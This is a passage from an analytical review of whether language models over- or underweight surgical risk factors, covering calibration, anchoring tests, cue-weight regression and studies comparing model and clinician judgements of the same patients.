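Comparing plain percentages here would misrepresent how heavily a model weights the operation. A second invented model multiplies everyone's odds by 2.45, which gives estimates of 38% after major surgery and 11.4% after minor surgery. These differ by nearly 27 percentage points, compared with 15 in the outcomes, so the model seems to exaggerate the importance of the operation. But on the log-odds scale the gap is 1.56, the same as in the outcomes, so the model weights the operation correctly even though it overestimates everyone's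 risk.

A model that anchors its estimates for every patient on the same middling figure gives too little weight to the operation. It might estimate 14% after major surgery and 8% after minor surgery.

| | After major surgery | After minor surgery | Log-odds gap | Ratio to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual complications | 20% | 5% | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Model that overweights the operation | 38% | 6% | 2.26 | 1.45 |
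| Model that overestimates everyone | 38% | 11.4% | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Model that stays near a middling figure | 14% | 8% | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Anchoring can therefore raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether the model anchors on the operation or on a general figure it applies to everyone.

A ratio slightly above 1 is not persuasive, because "overestimating everyone equally" can reasonably mean more than one thing. For example, a model that doubled each risk, to 40% and 10%, would have a ratio of 1.15. The ratio of 1.45 is harder to explain this way, since the model nearly doubled the risk after major surgery but raised the risk after minor surgery by only a fifth.

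Real patients differ in more than their operations, and because surgeons choose whom to operate on, a simple comparison of the two groups could misstate the operation's effect. The usual remedy is to fit two equations to the same patients, with the same cues in both:

log-odds of a complication = a + b × (major surgery) + c × (COPD) + …

log-odds in the model's estimate = A + B × (major surgery) + C × (COPD) + …

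The letter before each cue is that cue's weight with the others held constant. B ÷ b shows whether the model overweights the operation, and C ÷ c shows whether it overweights COPD. If B equals b and C equals c but A is larger than a, the model overestimates everyone's risk. The joint equations would also show if the model counts COPD twice, once by name and once through the ASA class, because at least one of those two cues would have too much weight.

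The test needs many patients. With 200 patients in each group of the invented example, there would be 40 complications after major surgery and 10 after minor surgery. The 95% confidence interval for the weight in outcomes would run from about 0.83 to 2.28. That includes the model's 2.26, so the study could not rule out that the model's weight was correct. With 1,000 patients in each group, the interval would narrow to about 1.23 to 1.88, which excludes 2.26. Most studies of language models in surgery are closer to 200 patients per group, or well below that.

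Outcomes also depend on care. Suppose a hospital watches patients closely after every major operation and so prevents some complications. The operation will then affect outcomes less there than in a hospital that does not, and a model trained on text about hospitals in general may appear to overweight it. The model's forecasts would still be wrong for that hospital, but because it lacked information about local practice, which local data could supply.

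### Models that overestimate everyone

Language models commonly overestimate every patient's risk, so researchers have to rule this out before they attribute a high estimate to a particular cue. *MedJev* (2026), for example, tested a model of the same name on medical examinations and on predictions about real patients. The model's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died. Its confidence in its examination answers, however, was close to its actual rate of correct answers.

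The size of the calibration error suggests that the model was too pessimistic across the whole range, for patients it ranked as low risk as well as high risk. Expected calibration error groups predictions by size and averages the gaps between the predicted and observed rates. For deaths in hospital it was 0.286, which equals the difference between the average predicted rate (31.2%) and the observed rate (2.6%). The two can be equal only if no group's predictions were too low on average.

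*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini among other models, also found that models can misjudge the scale of risk and still rank people well on a range of prediction tasks. In triage, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sense and Sensitivity* that language models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did.

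This kind of caution can look like skill. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists on patients who had bled around the brain. The model rated fewer patients "low risk" than the specialists did, both among those who later lost blood supply to part of the brain and among those who stayed well. The researchers attribute its lower rate of false reassurance to a more cautious threshold, not to a better ability to tell the patients apart.

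A model that overestimates every patient's risk is easier to correct than one that gives the operation too much weight and lung function too little. Recalibration adjusts a model's estimates to fit observed rates, for instance by turning every estimate of 31% into 3%. *MedJev* notes that a correction fitted to one set of patients may not help with another. Recalibration cannot fix the weighting, because two patients with the same estimate will receive the same corrected figure, even if one estimate comes mainly from a frightening operation and the other from lungs that barely work.

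### Overweighting without anchoring

Even a ratio well above 1 would not show anchoring, because a model can give an operation too much weight at the start and then adjust correctly to everything else.

To continue the example, suppose that complications occur in 20% of all major surgery patients but only 10% of those who can climb two flights of stairs. Learning that a patient can climb the stairs should multiply the odds of complications by 0.44, a change of −0.81 on the log-odds scale. A model that starts at 38% and adjusts fully will come down to 21%. This is about twice the true risk, but only because the starting estimate was too high. A model that comes down only to 34% is anchoring, because it has changed its log-odds by −0.17, about a fifth of what the evidence warrants.

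A researcher can tell these two models apart by asking for an estimate before and after adding the fact about the stairs to the record. A final estimate from the complete record is less informative. It could show that the fact had too little influence, but not whether an earlier answer caused this or the model would underweight the fact wherever it appeared. Swapping the order of the facts would help separate these explanations.

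Srirag and colleagues collected judgements at successive points in their emergency conversations, and found that more evidence did not improve them. The closest equivalent in the operating theatre is *AnesTRACE* (2026), a benchmark of decisions during anaesthesia. Its error analysis covered five models, including proprietary, general-purpose and medical ones. In 28.1% to 41.3% of the decision sequences flagged as faulty, the models ignored new evidence, and in a similar share they were inconsistent over time. They also repeatedly misjudged how serious the situation was.

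Those percentages cover only the faulty sequences, so they do not mean that the models ignored new evidence in a third of all operations. Anchoring is also only one possible reason for ignoring new evidence. A model may miss a fall in blood pressure because it gives too much weight to its earlier assessment, or because it handles long records badly. But the results make insufficient adjustment a realistic concern in surgery, and a study of fixed records would miss it.

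### Tests of cue weights outside surgery

Researchers have made partial versions of the overweighting comparison in other fields. The closest is on screening for early chronic kidney disease. *LLM4CKD* (2026) compared the importance language models gave to risk factors with the ranking from a neural network trained on patient data, and with risk ratios, which show how much more common the disease is among people with each factor. The network ranked high blood pressure, age of 60 or over and red blood cells in the urine highest, and these also had strong risk ratios. Several language models gave more importance to diabetes, anaemia and obesity.

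One would expect this pattern if models rely on the risk factors that medical texts mention most. The researchers describe diabetes, anaemia and obesity as broadly recognized clinical risk factors, and the factors the network ranked highest as more specific to the people in the study. That description also suggests a defence of the language models. Diabetes does damage kidneys, and a ranking that differs from one network's ranking in one group of people could still work well in another group. Rankings also don't show how much weight each factor gets. Two judges can both rank the operation first while one gives it twice as much weight as the other does, so comparing ranks cannot produce a figure like 1.45.

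An earlier comparison, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), asked models to predict people's incomes from American census data. The researchers shuffled one fact at a time among the people and measured how far the AUROC fell. The Llama 3 models relied heavily on occupation, and the large models studied made little use of age, sex or race. The patterns were similar before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that models learn much of how to weigh such facts during pretraining. This is consistent with Owusu and colleagues' finding that anchoring is already present before instruction tuning. But a fall in AUROC, like a ranking, reflects only how much a fact helps to put people in order, so it cannot show whether the model's estimates move too far.

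Overweighting is easiest to detect when a fact should have no weight at all. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) had language models score patients' risk of admission to hospital in 44,000 simulations, and added clinically irrelevant facts to the patient descriptions. The scores shifted significantly in nearly all settings. The instability levelled off after a few such facts, so a fairly ordinary amount of irrelevant detail in a record may be enough to cause it. But this does not show that models overweight the operation or COPD, which should carry weight well above zero. A model could be affected by irrelevant details and still judge the main risk factors about right.

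### Evidence from surgical patients

No published study appears to report that language models anchor on surgical complexity or comorbidities. Nor does any appear to have compared how heavily a model weighs either factor with how strongly that factor predicts surgical outcomes. The claim that models overweight these factors in surgery is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, supported only by indirect evidence from studies with other aims.

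Those aims have mostly been practical. In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication* (2024), Chung and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and concluded that general-purpose models could already help hospitals sort patients by risk before surgery. They thought the model's written explanations would be more useful to clinicians than the predictions alone, as a starting point for a fuller assessment. However, an explanation can mention the operation and three comorbidities without showing how many percentage points each one added to the predicted risk. Chung and colleagues also called for large prospective studies, especially of rare outcomes, and for comparisons with existing prediction tools.

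Many later studies scored models against clinicians. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* (Bellini, Panizzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies published between 2023 and January 2026, with 227,059 patients, 97.9% of whom came from two studies. Pooled agreement between the chatbots and the clinicians was 90%, but the confidence interval ran from 42% to 99%. For risk assessment other than ASA grading, agreement was 73%, with an interval from 10% to 98%. Agreement exceeded 90% in typical cases and fell as low as 63.9% in complex cases and ASA class IV.

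That fall would be expected if the models overreact to illness, but also if sick patients are harder to assess or if the clinicians overreact. A model that copied clinicians' excessive weight on comorbidities would score perfectly in such a study. Bellini and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They also noted that all eleven studies reported some benefit from the chatbots, which may mean that disappointing results go unpublished.

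The same problem affects ASA grading. *Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification* (Iwabu, Juri and colleagues, 2026) used specialists' grades as the reference standard for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The problem also affects a Stanford tool, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, that identifies surgical patients who need extra medical care. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when physicians rejected the tool's suggestions, their most common reason was that the patient was not complex enough.

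Scoring a model against an expert panel can also hide overestimation. *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment* had three senior orthopaedic professors review 292 joint replacement patients and mark each as high or low risk in ten categories, without knowing the patients' outcomes. The researchers defined a model's accuracy as the number of patients it marked as high risk divided by the number the professors marked. If the professors marked 20 patients and the model marked 20 different ones, its accuracy would be 100%. The measure describes the number of high-risk patients at a hospital, which may help with planning beds, but it cannot show which cues led the model to the right or wrong patients.

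Some studies test models without giving them the patients' comorbidities. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* tested Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on how to treat unruptured brain aneurysms. The specialists who had decided the real cases knew about the comorbidities, but the models did not, because the researchers could not extract them reliably from the records. Disagreements between the models and the specialists could therefore come from this missing information. The paper names confirmation bias as a subject for future work.

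#### Urgency after an operation

Schwarzkopf, Bereuter and colleagues (2025), in *Postoperative complication management*, found that language models clearly tended to overstate urgency. They wrote six cases of patients who had become unwell after surgery and asked whether each was an emergency, defined as an immediate threat to life and health. By their reference standard, two were emergencies, a stroke and a leak from the pancreas. The other four were a small warning bleed, a leak from a join in the bowel, a blocked bowel, and COVID-19 with a wound infection. The researchers gave each case to GPT-3 ten times in December 2022 and to GPT-4 ten times in early 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused to answer.

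The human participants gave 131 assessments, more than half from medical students and the rest from surgeons, nurses and other clinical staff. The abstract lists their triage accuracy as 84.8%, but the counts in the paper's results add up to 41 correct answers out of 131, or 31%.

| | Emergencies recognised | Other cases called emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 20 of 20 | 37 of 40 |
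| Human participants | 31 of 33 | 88 of 98 |

On these counts, either the models shared a tendency with people, or both disagreed with the researchers' definition of an emergency. The second possibility deserves some weight, because all eleven senior surgeons who judged the leaking bowel join called it an emergency. The researchers also asked the models only "Is this patient case an emergency?", without giving the strict definition, and a bowel leak that needs treatment within hours is an emergency in the everyday sense.

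The study cannot show what caused the overestimates either. Every patient had recently had an operation, and the study included no matching patients without one and no versions of a case in which only the size of the operation changed. A model that calls nearly everything an emergency may be reacting to the surgery, to the symptoms, or to being asked at all. With six cases and yes-or-no answers, the results fit general overcaution at least as well as they fit overweighting of the operation.

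#### Counting comorbidities

Before a model can give comorbidities the right weight, it has to identify them correctly. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, tested this step on the German-language diagnosis lists of 200 orthopaedic patients, with 50 in each ASA class from I to IV. Seventeen models calculated the Charlson score, both with and without written scoring rules, and three clinicians agreed on a reference score for each patient. The best commercial and open models, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, matched the reference score exactly in these proportions of patients:

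| ASA class | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with rules | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| II | 92% | 86% | 86% | 92% |
| III | 62% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| IV | 46% | 34% | 36% | 56% |

Part of the decline occurs because sicker patients are harder to score. Most of the class I patients were under 50 and had few illnesses to score, whereas with eight diagnoses there are many chances to be wrong by a point. The clinicians also agreed with one another less about the sicker patients. About a quarter of the disagreements had no right answer because the list lacked necessary detail, such as the stage of "renal insufficiency", which determines the points.

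The three clinicians re-examined the 51 patients for whom GPT-5, without the rules, had given a different score from their reference score. They preferred the model's score in 17 cases and their own in 22, and could not settle the other 12. They knew which score was which, so they may have favoured their own.

These results make the overweighting test harder to interpret. A model that gives wrong risk estimates for very sick patients may have misread their illnesses but weighted them correctly. An exact-match score can't show whether a model tends to exaggerate illness, because it treats an answer that is a point too high the same as one that is a point too low. To measure weighting, researchers should therefore first check that the model has recorded the right comorbidities, or give it a clear list of them.

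#### Lung cancer surgery

The most promising material for a proper test comes from *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026), which used a Buffalo, New York, cancer centre's records of 3,094 patients who had lung cancer surgery between 2009 and 2023. Its system, MIRACLE, predicts complications from 17 clinical facts, measurements from chest scans, and a language model's written explanation of why the patient is or is not at high risk. Surgeons can edit the explanation, which changes the predicted risk.

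The researchers used three open models: Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenBioLLM-70B. They also asked each one for its own estimate of the probability of complications. Chest surgeons with an average of nearly 18 years' experience judged whether patients from the same test group were likely to have complications, and gave brief reasons. MIRACLE was better than the language models alone at distinguishing patients who had complications from those who did not.

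Pandey (2026), the supplement to the paper, shows one case in which all the models' remarks were better than the surgeon's and another in which the surgeon's was the best. It also describes a 66-year-old woman in ASA class II who was about to have a lobe of her lung removed. The surgeon expected a low risk of complications and cited her good breathing tests, her fitness, her small tumour and the choice of operation. A language model also described her as low risk. In this case, at least, neither the surgeon nor the model treated a substantial operation and a history of smoking as decisive.

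A model can make a remark that a surgeon would endorse and still give a poor estimate. Each prompt also included a reference text, prepared with surgeons and cancer specialists, on how different risk factors lead to complications. Any weight the models gave to lung function or the type of operation may have come partly from that text.

The choice of test patients would also obscure overestimation. Complications occurred in 53.5% of the 200 test patients, compared with 22.6% of the 2,694 training patients, so a model that overestimated everyone's risk would look better calibrated in the test than among typical patients. But the language models needed no training on these records, so researchers could collect their estimates for all 3,094 patients and compare how strongly each clinical fact influenced the estimates with how strongly it predicted actual complications.

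## Clinicians and models judging the same patients

Comparing a model's judgments with patients' outcomes can show that the model overweights a cue, but not whether clinicians would have done better with the same record. To support a claim that models share clinicians' biases or add new ones, researchers therefore need clinicians to judge the same patients.

The invented model in the earlier example gave major surgery a weight of 2.26 on the log-odds scale, but the outcomes justified only 1.56. Suppose clinicians estimate the risk for the same patients, and an analyst fits a third equation to their estimates. If the clinicians' weight is also about 2.26, the model shares their bias and may have learned it from them. If their weight is 1.56, only the model is biased. If it is 2.8, the model is biased, but less so than the clinicians it would advise.

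### What has to be the same

Clinicians and models should read identical text when they are compared. Researchers often compare a model's answer with the treating doctor's decision, but that doctor had met the patient. An anaesthetist can learn a good deal from how a patient walks into the clinic that never reaches the notes. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthetists graded 20 written cases, and between 14% and 50% of them, depending on the case, said they wanted to see the patient. Clinicians who have only text are doing an unfamiliar job and may do it worse than their usual one, so a model that outperforms them on written cases might not do so when they can see the patient.

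Clinicians and models should also answer the same question on the same scale. A doctor deciding whether to book an intensive care bed considers how many beds are free, while a model estimating the chance of death does not. Small differences in format can matter too. The anaesthetists could add the letter E to a grade for an emergency. The models' prompt mentioned this, but its list of options had no emergency grades and used E for a request to examine the patient. Three of the four models left the E off a case that most anaesthetists had graded IV E, possibly because of the layout.

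Neither the clinicians nor the models being compared should set the reference standard. The patient's outcome meets this condition. An expert panel can meet it only if its members are not among those clinicians and set the standard before they see anyone's answers.

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tried to measure how seeing a model's answer first affects a reviewer. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of 277 English patients to find unsafe prescriptions. One clinician then assessed its output and agreed with it in 95.7% of cases about whether the patient had a problem. The researchers calculated from repeated runs that a second run of the model would match the first in only 87.8% of cases. They treated this figure as a ceiling for agreement between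 the clinician and the model, and attributed the excess to anchoring by the clinician.

The ceiling is too low, though. If a model flags a patient in nine runs out of ten, two runs agree 82% of the time, but a clinician who always flags that patient agrees with 90% of the runs. By the same calculation, an independent reviewer could have agreed with this model in up to about 93.5% of cases. The observed agreement was about two percentage points higher, a difference of six patients that could be due to chance. The concern about unblinded review is still reasonable, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

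### Forecasts scored against outcomes

A good example of how to compare clinicians with a model comes from before the era of language models. *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2018) tested an early version of MySurgeryRisk against 20 physicians who worked in surgical intensive care. Between them, the physicians judged 150 past surgical patients from summaries of the same electronic records that the algorithm used. The physicians and the algorithm estimated the risk of six complications, and the researchers compared these estimates with the patients' actual outcomes. Across the six complications, the physicians' AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 and the algorithm's from 0.64 to 0.85.

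The physicians gave estimates that were too high for patients who escaped a complication and too low for patients who had one. Any imperfect forecaster does this to some extent, because the outcome is always 0% or 100% and a sensible forecast is usually in between. The differences between complications are more informative. The physicians tended to overestimate death, cardiovascular complications and severe sepsis, and to underestimate kidney injury and long stays in intensive care. General caution would have raised their estimates for all six complications. Brennan and colleagues suggest that physicians overestimate the events that have the worst personal and professional consequences when missed.

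The closest equivalent with language models concerns emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions within 30 days, not surgery. For the 2025 preprint *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models*, researchers took 404 cases from electronic records and had GPT-5 turn them into written vignettes. Thirty-five physicians and eight language models judged the vignettes. CLMBR-T, a conventional machine-learning model trained on structured health records, used the original data. The abstract reports calibration only indirectly, as the correlation between how confident a forecaster was and how well it performed, and gives no such figure for the language models:

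| Forecaster | AUROC | Correlation of confidence with performance |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-T | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Large language models (DeepSeek V3, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5) | 0.74 | not given |
| Physicians, pooled | 0.65 | 0.07 (not significant) |

The correlation does not measure calibration in the usual sense, because a forecaster can be more accurate when more confident and still predict twice as many admissions as occur.

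The comparison between physicians and language models is close to fair, since both read the same text and neither determined the outcome. One flaw is that GPT-5 was tested on vignettes it had written. CLMBR-T had a different advantage, because only it had access to details that were lost when the records were turned into vignettes.

Pooling their estimates may also have made the physicians look worse than they were. Suppose one doctor gives 10% to a patient who stays well and 20% to one who is admitted, while a colleague gives 40% and 60% to two similar patients. Each doctor has ranked their own patients correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Pooling the four estimates places the first doctor's admitted patient (20%) below the second doctor's well patient (40%), which lowers the AUROC to 0.75. A single model avoids this problem because it applies the same scale to every patient. Individual physicians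 in the preprint scored between 0.55 and 0.83, and three of the 35 beat CLMBR-T.

The language models' judgements also correlated more strongly with the physicians' (0.51 to 0.65) than CLMBR-T's did (0.37). This could be because the language models had absorbed clinicians' habits of thought, or because the language models and physicians responded to the same facts in the vignettes while CLMBR-T responded to others. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by fitting the equations for cue weights to all three sets of forecasts.

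### ASA grades scored against other clinicians

No outcome proves an ASA class right or wrong, so researchers score models against clinicians' grades. The study with 228 anaesthetists, from Denmark, England and India, used the most common answer to each case as the reference. In January 2026 the researchers gave the same 20 cases to four models, nine times each. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference on 18 cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet matched it on 17 each. The paper reports 15 matches for Perplexity, although the grades it lists for that model match on 18.

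Those scores are higher than a typical anaesthetist's. On average, about 62% of the anaesthetists chose the most common grade for a case, so a typical anaesthetist would match it in 12 or 13 cases out of 20. Models learn from many people's writing, so they might well resemble the group more than any one member does. Disagreements were concentrated in the cases that also divided the anaesthetists.

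Apart from the missing letter E, the models' listed grades differ from the reference seven times, four times towards a sicker class and three times towards a healthier one. For example, 54% of the anaesthetists put one patient in class III and 35% in class IV, while three of the models chose IV. For another patient, 54% of the anaesthetists chose class III and 41% chose class II, while three models chose II. These disagreements show no sign that the models give comorbidities more weight than anaesthetists do, though twenty cases are too few to exclude a modest tendency to exaggerate illness.

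Iwabu and colleagues used real patients, 32 people who had heart or major blood vessel surgery in Osaka. Two trainees, two specialists and four model settings graded identical summaries in their 2026 pilot study, and a panel of five specialists agreed on a reference grade for each patient. The proportions that matched the panel exactly were:

| Rater | Exact match with the panel | Patients placed in class IV |
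|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 42.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 75.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 68.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Fast | 62.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 High Thinking | 59.4% | 19% |

The two specialists placed 38% of patients in class IV. They also sat on the panel, so how closely they matched it would mean little. Iwabu and colleagues therefore describe their results as agreement rather than accuracy.

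The summaries also limit what the pilot can show about bias, because they included heart scans, lung tests and some blood results only when these were abnormal. This removed much of the reassuring evidence, so a judge who notices alarming facts and ignores reassuring ones would have been at no disadvantage. For example, a summary of the invented pancreatic patient would have left out the normal heart scan. The models also graded all 32 patients in one conversation, so their earlier grades could have influenced later ones.

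Scoring a model by its agreement with most clinicians cannot reveal a bias that those clinicians share, and it can penalise a model that lacks the bias. If most anaesthetists graded patients one class higher before frightening operations, a model that did not would appear to underestimate illness, and tuning it to agree with them would introduce the bias.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a survey that 137 American physicians had answered in 2017. The survey asked which services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, they would discuss with two patients in a long or a short visit. The models' rankings correlated with the physicians' at 0.83 on average. But judged by earlier researchers' estimates of how many years of life each service would add for each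 patient, physicians gave too little priority to diet and exercise, and the models gave them even less. In short visits, 38% of physicians said they would probably discuss such lifestyle services, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians that the models played.

The models reproduced one of the physicians' blind spots and made it worse. Several models were still more efficient overall, gaining more years of life per chosen service than the physicians did, partly because they chose fewer services. Reporting only the correlation would have hidden both results.

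### The Stanford co-management tool

The most detailed comparison in surgical care comes from Stanford, where Wang and colleagues built a tool to identify which surgical patients need co-management, in which hospital physicians look after a patient's other illnesses alongside the surgical team. The tool reads the anaesthetist's note and the medication list, and gives a strong flag, a weak flag or no flag.

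The researchers developed the tool on 232 past cases from neurosurgery, orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat surgery. Two senior physicians and a medical student, all study authors, reviewed the charts and agreed on the correct label for each case. Measured against those labels, physicians' decisions during routine care were 75% accurate, and the tool running on OpenAI's o3-mini was 96% accurate. The physicians identified 55% of the patients who qualified (a sensitivity of 0.55), while o3-mini identified 91%. The physicians' specificity, the share of unsuitable patients they correctly left out, was 1.0. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 performed about as well as o3-mini, but GPT-4o-mini was less accurate than the physicians, at 71%.

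The gap of 21 percentage points is hard to interpret because the model and the physicians had different tasks. The model applied a written checklist on which any one of ten items, including diabetes, high blood pressure and a past stroke, was enough for a strong flag. The physicians were deciding whom to look after the next day. The team that built the tool also supplied the labels and was still refining the prompt during this phase, which may have made the model look better.

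From September 2025 to February 2026, the tool sorted 6,193 scheduled cases. Physicians saw its recommendation and could record whether they expected to co-manage the patient, and did so for 1,077 cases. With their answers as the reference standard, the tool's sensitivity was 0.94 and its specificity 0.74. The physicians did not respond equally often to each kind of recommendation:

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Cases with feedback | Physician expected to co-manage |
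|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 (63%) |
| Weak flag | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 (23%) |
| No flag | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 19 (3%) |

Flagged patients are overrepresented in the feedback, which distorts the published sensitivity and specificity. If cases with and without feedback were similar among both flagged and unflagged patients, the physicians would have wanted to co-manage about 150 of the 4,611 unflagged patients, not 19. Over all 6,193 cases, the tool's sensitivity would then be about 0.86 and its specificity about 0.87. It would have missed more patients and raised fewer false alarms than the published figures indicate.

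Physicians rejected 203 flags. The most common reason, given in 76 cases, was "insufficient complexity", meaning the patient met some of the criteria but did not seem ill enough. In 30 others, the planned level of care was unsuitable, often because a high-risk neurosurgical patient was going to intensive care, which the service does not cover.

The model was right about at least some of the 76 cases, although they seem to show it giving too much weight to comorbidities. Wang and colleagues checked 15 of them, chosen at random from patients whom the service never saw. Six clearly met the criteria, for instance because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The other nine were borderline cases on which physicians could reasonably have disagreed. The reviewers also examined 15 patients whom physicians had rejected for the same reason but the service later saw anyway. They found that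 the physician had overlooked a qualifying illness in six and that the patient's condition had become more complicated in five.

Some of the physicians' rejections were therefore mistakes by the service's own rules. But a reviewer who asks whether a patient met the checklist will tend to agree with a tool that applies the checklist. The invented pancreatic patient would have received a strong flag for his diabetes however well he controlled it, because the prompt included an instruction to flag diabetes. If that gives diabetes too much weight, the people who wrote the criteria are at fault. To find out who was right about the 76 patients, the researchers would need to compare those patients' rate of medical complications with the rate among patients whom both the tool and the physicians passed over.

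Physicians wanted to co-manage 19 unflagged patients. Wang and colleagues attributed two of these misses to the language model. Seven of the patients had a problem that the checklist left out, such as active substance use. The study is good evidence that o3-mini could apply a list of comorbidities to real notes, but it provides little evidence about how the model would weigh comorbidities without a list.

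### An anchoring test on experts and models

Unlike the comparisons above, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced an anchor. It used questions that Polish disability boards ask about people with conditions such as autism. One version of each case described the person's difficulties first, while the other spread difficulties and strengths through the text. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists each judged ten cases, in a test that also included a separate manipulation with photographs. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged both versions of every case three times. The clinicians and models rated how well each person functioned and said whether the person needed constant or long-term care.

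The order of the facts had no significant effect on the experts or the models, whereas Wang and Redelmeier found that GPT-4 was far less likely to list a lung clot when the case opened with COPD. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but this experiment is too weak to establish that. The samples were small, and Wodziński and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation may have been too subtle. The judgements were also erratic, with no significant relationship between ratings of functioning and decisions about care in either group, so a small effect of order would be hard to detect.

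The clearest difference was between psychologists and physicians. Psychologists granted support more often, although both groups rated the people's functioning similarly. The models' decisions were similar to the physicians'. In interviews, most physicians described "basic life needs" as eating, washing and moving about, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. Most of the models used the physicians' definition. Whether the models appear to agree with experts or to be too strict therefore depends on which profession they are compared with.

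### Whether the errors fall on the same patients

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser argued in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) that two groups can show the same bias on average and still make their mistakes on different patients. A clinician may anchor on a first impression, and a model may anchor because of the prompt's wording or order. If these errors occur in different patients, the clinician and the model could catch each other's mistakes. But if models have learned clinicians' habits from clinicians' writing, as Mahajan and colleagues suggest, the errors are more likely to coincide, and a second opinion from the model will add false reassurance.

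In the Osaka results, GPT-5.2's Instant and Thinking settings had similar scores but made most of their errors on different patients. Instant differed from the panel on eight of the 32 patients and Thinking on ten. Instant placed 20 patients in class IV and Thinking placed six there, so they must have disagreed about at least 14. At least one setting was wrong in each disagreement, so both can have been wrong about at most four of the same patients.

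Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt a model. A clinician records a judgement without help, the model judges the same information, and the evaluators score both against a standard they fixed in advance. Each case then goes into one cell of a two-by-two table. Their worked example has 1,000 invented cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
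| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of the 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). The table has 15, which is 2.1 times as many. The model would catch 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, but it is wrong more often in the cases the clinician gets wrong (15 of 95, or 15.8%) than in those the clinician gets right (60 of 905, or 6.6%).

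If a clinician and a model share more errors than chance would predict, that does not prove they share a bias, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each errs in 2% of 500 routine cases and 20% of 500 difficult ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. Each is then wrong in 11% of all cases, so multiplying their overall error rates predicts about 12 shared errors in 1,000 cases. The expected number is actually about 20, nearly all in the difficult group. Analysts should therefore tabulate shared errors separately for each level of difficulty.

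The method also needs many cases. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of shared errors runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass that test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

They know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own patients. The Stanford team could have made one, since it scored the physicians and the model on the same 232 cases, but it reported their errors separately. The model was wrong in about 4% of cases, so both can have been wrong in no more than about 4%, and the physicians must have been wrong when the model was right in at least 21%.

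In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 invented patients in simulated Polish primary care consultations. The systems were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a medical product called Doctorina. In eight cases, all five systems missed the main diagnosis. In seven of these, every physician who saw the case missed it too. One would expect only about two or three such cases if the physicians' errors were unrelated to the systems' errors, since physicians missed 43% of diagnoses overall and only one or two saw each case.

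The overlap covers only eight cases, and most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina. The overlap may also be due more to the cases than to the judges, because when every system and physician rejects the official answer, that answer may be wrong, or the simulated patient may not have revealed the decisive fact. The AI systems otherwise tended to miss different cases. Doctorina missed 27 diagnoses, 19 of which at least one of the other four systems got right.

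Estimates of surgical risk are also hard to judge, because one patient's outcome rarely shows whether an estimate was right. If the invented pancreatic patient dies, an estimate of 4% was still correct. Evaluators could instead count an error whenever an estimate is more than double the death rate among closely comparable patients, if they have enough such patients to know the rate.

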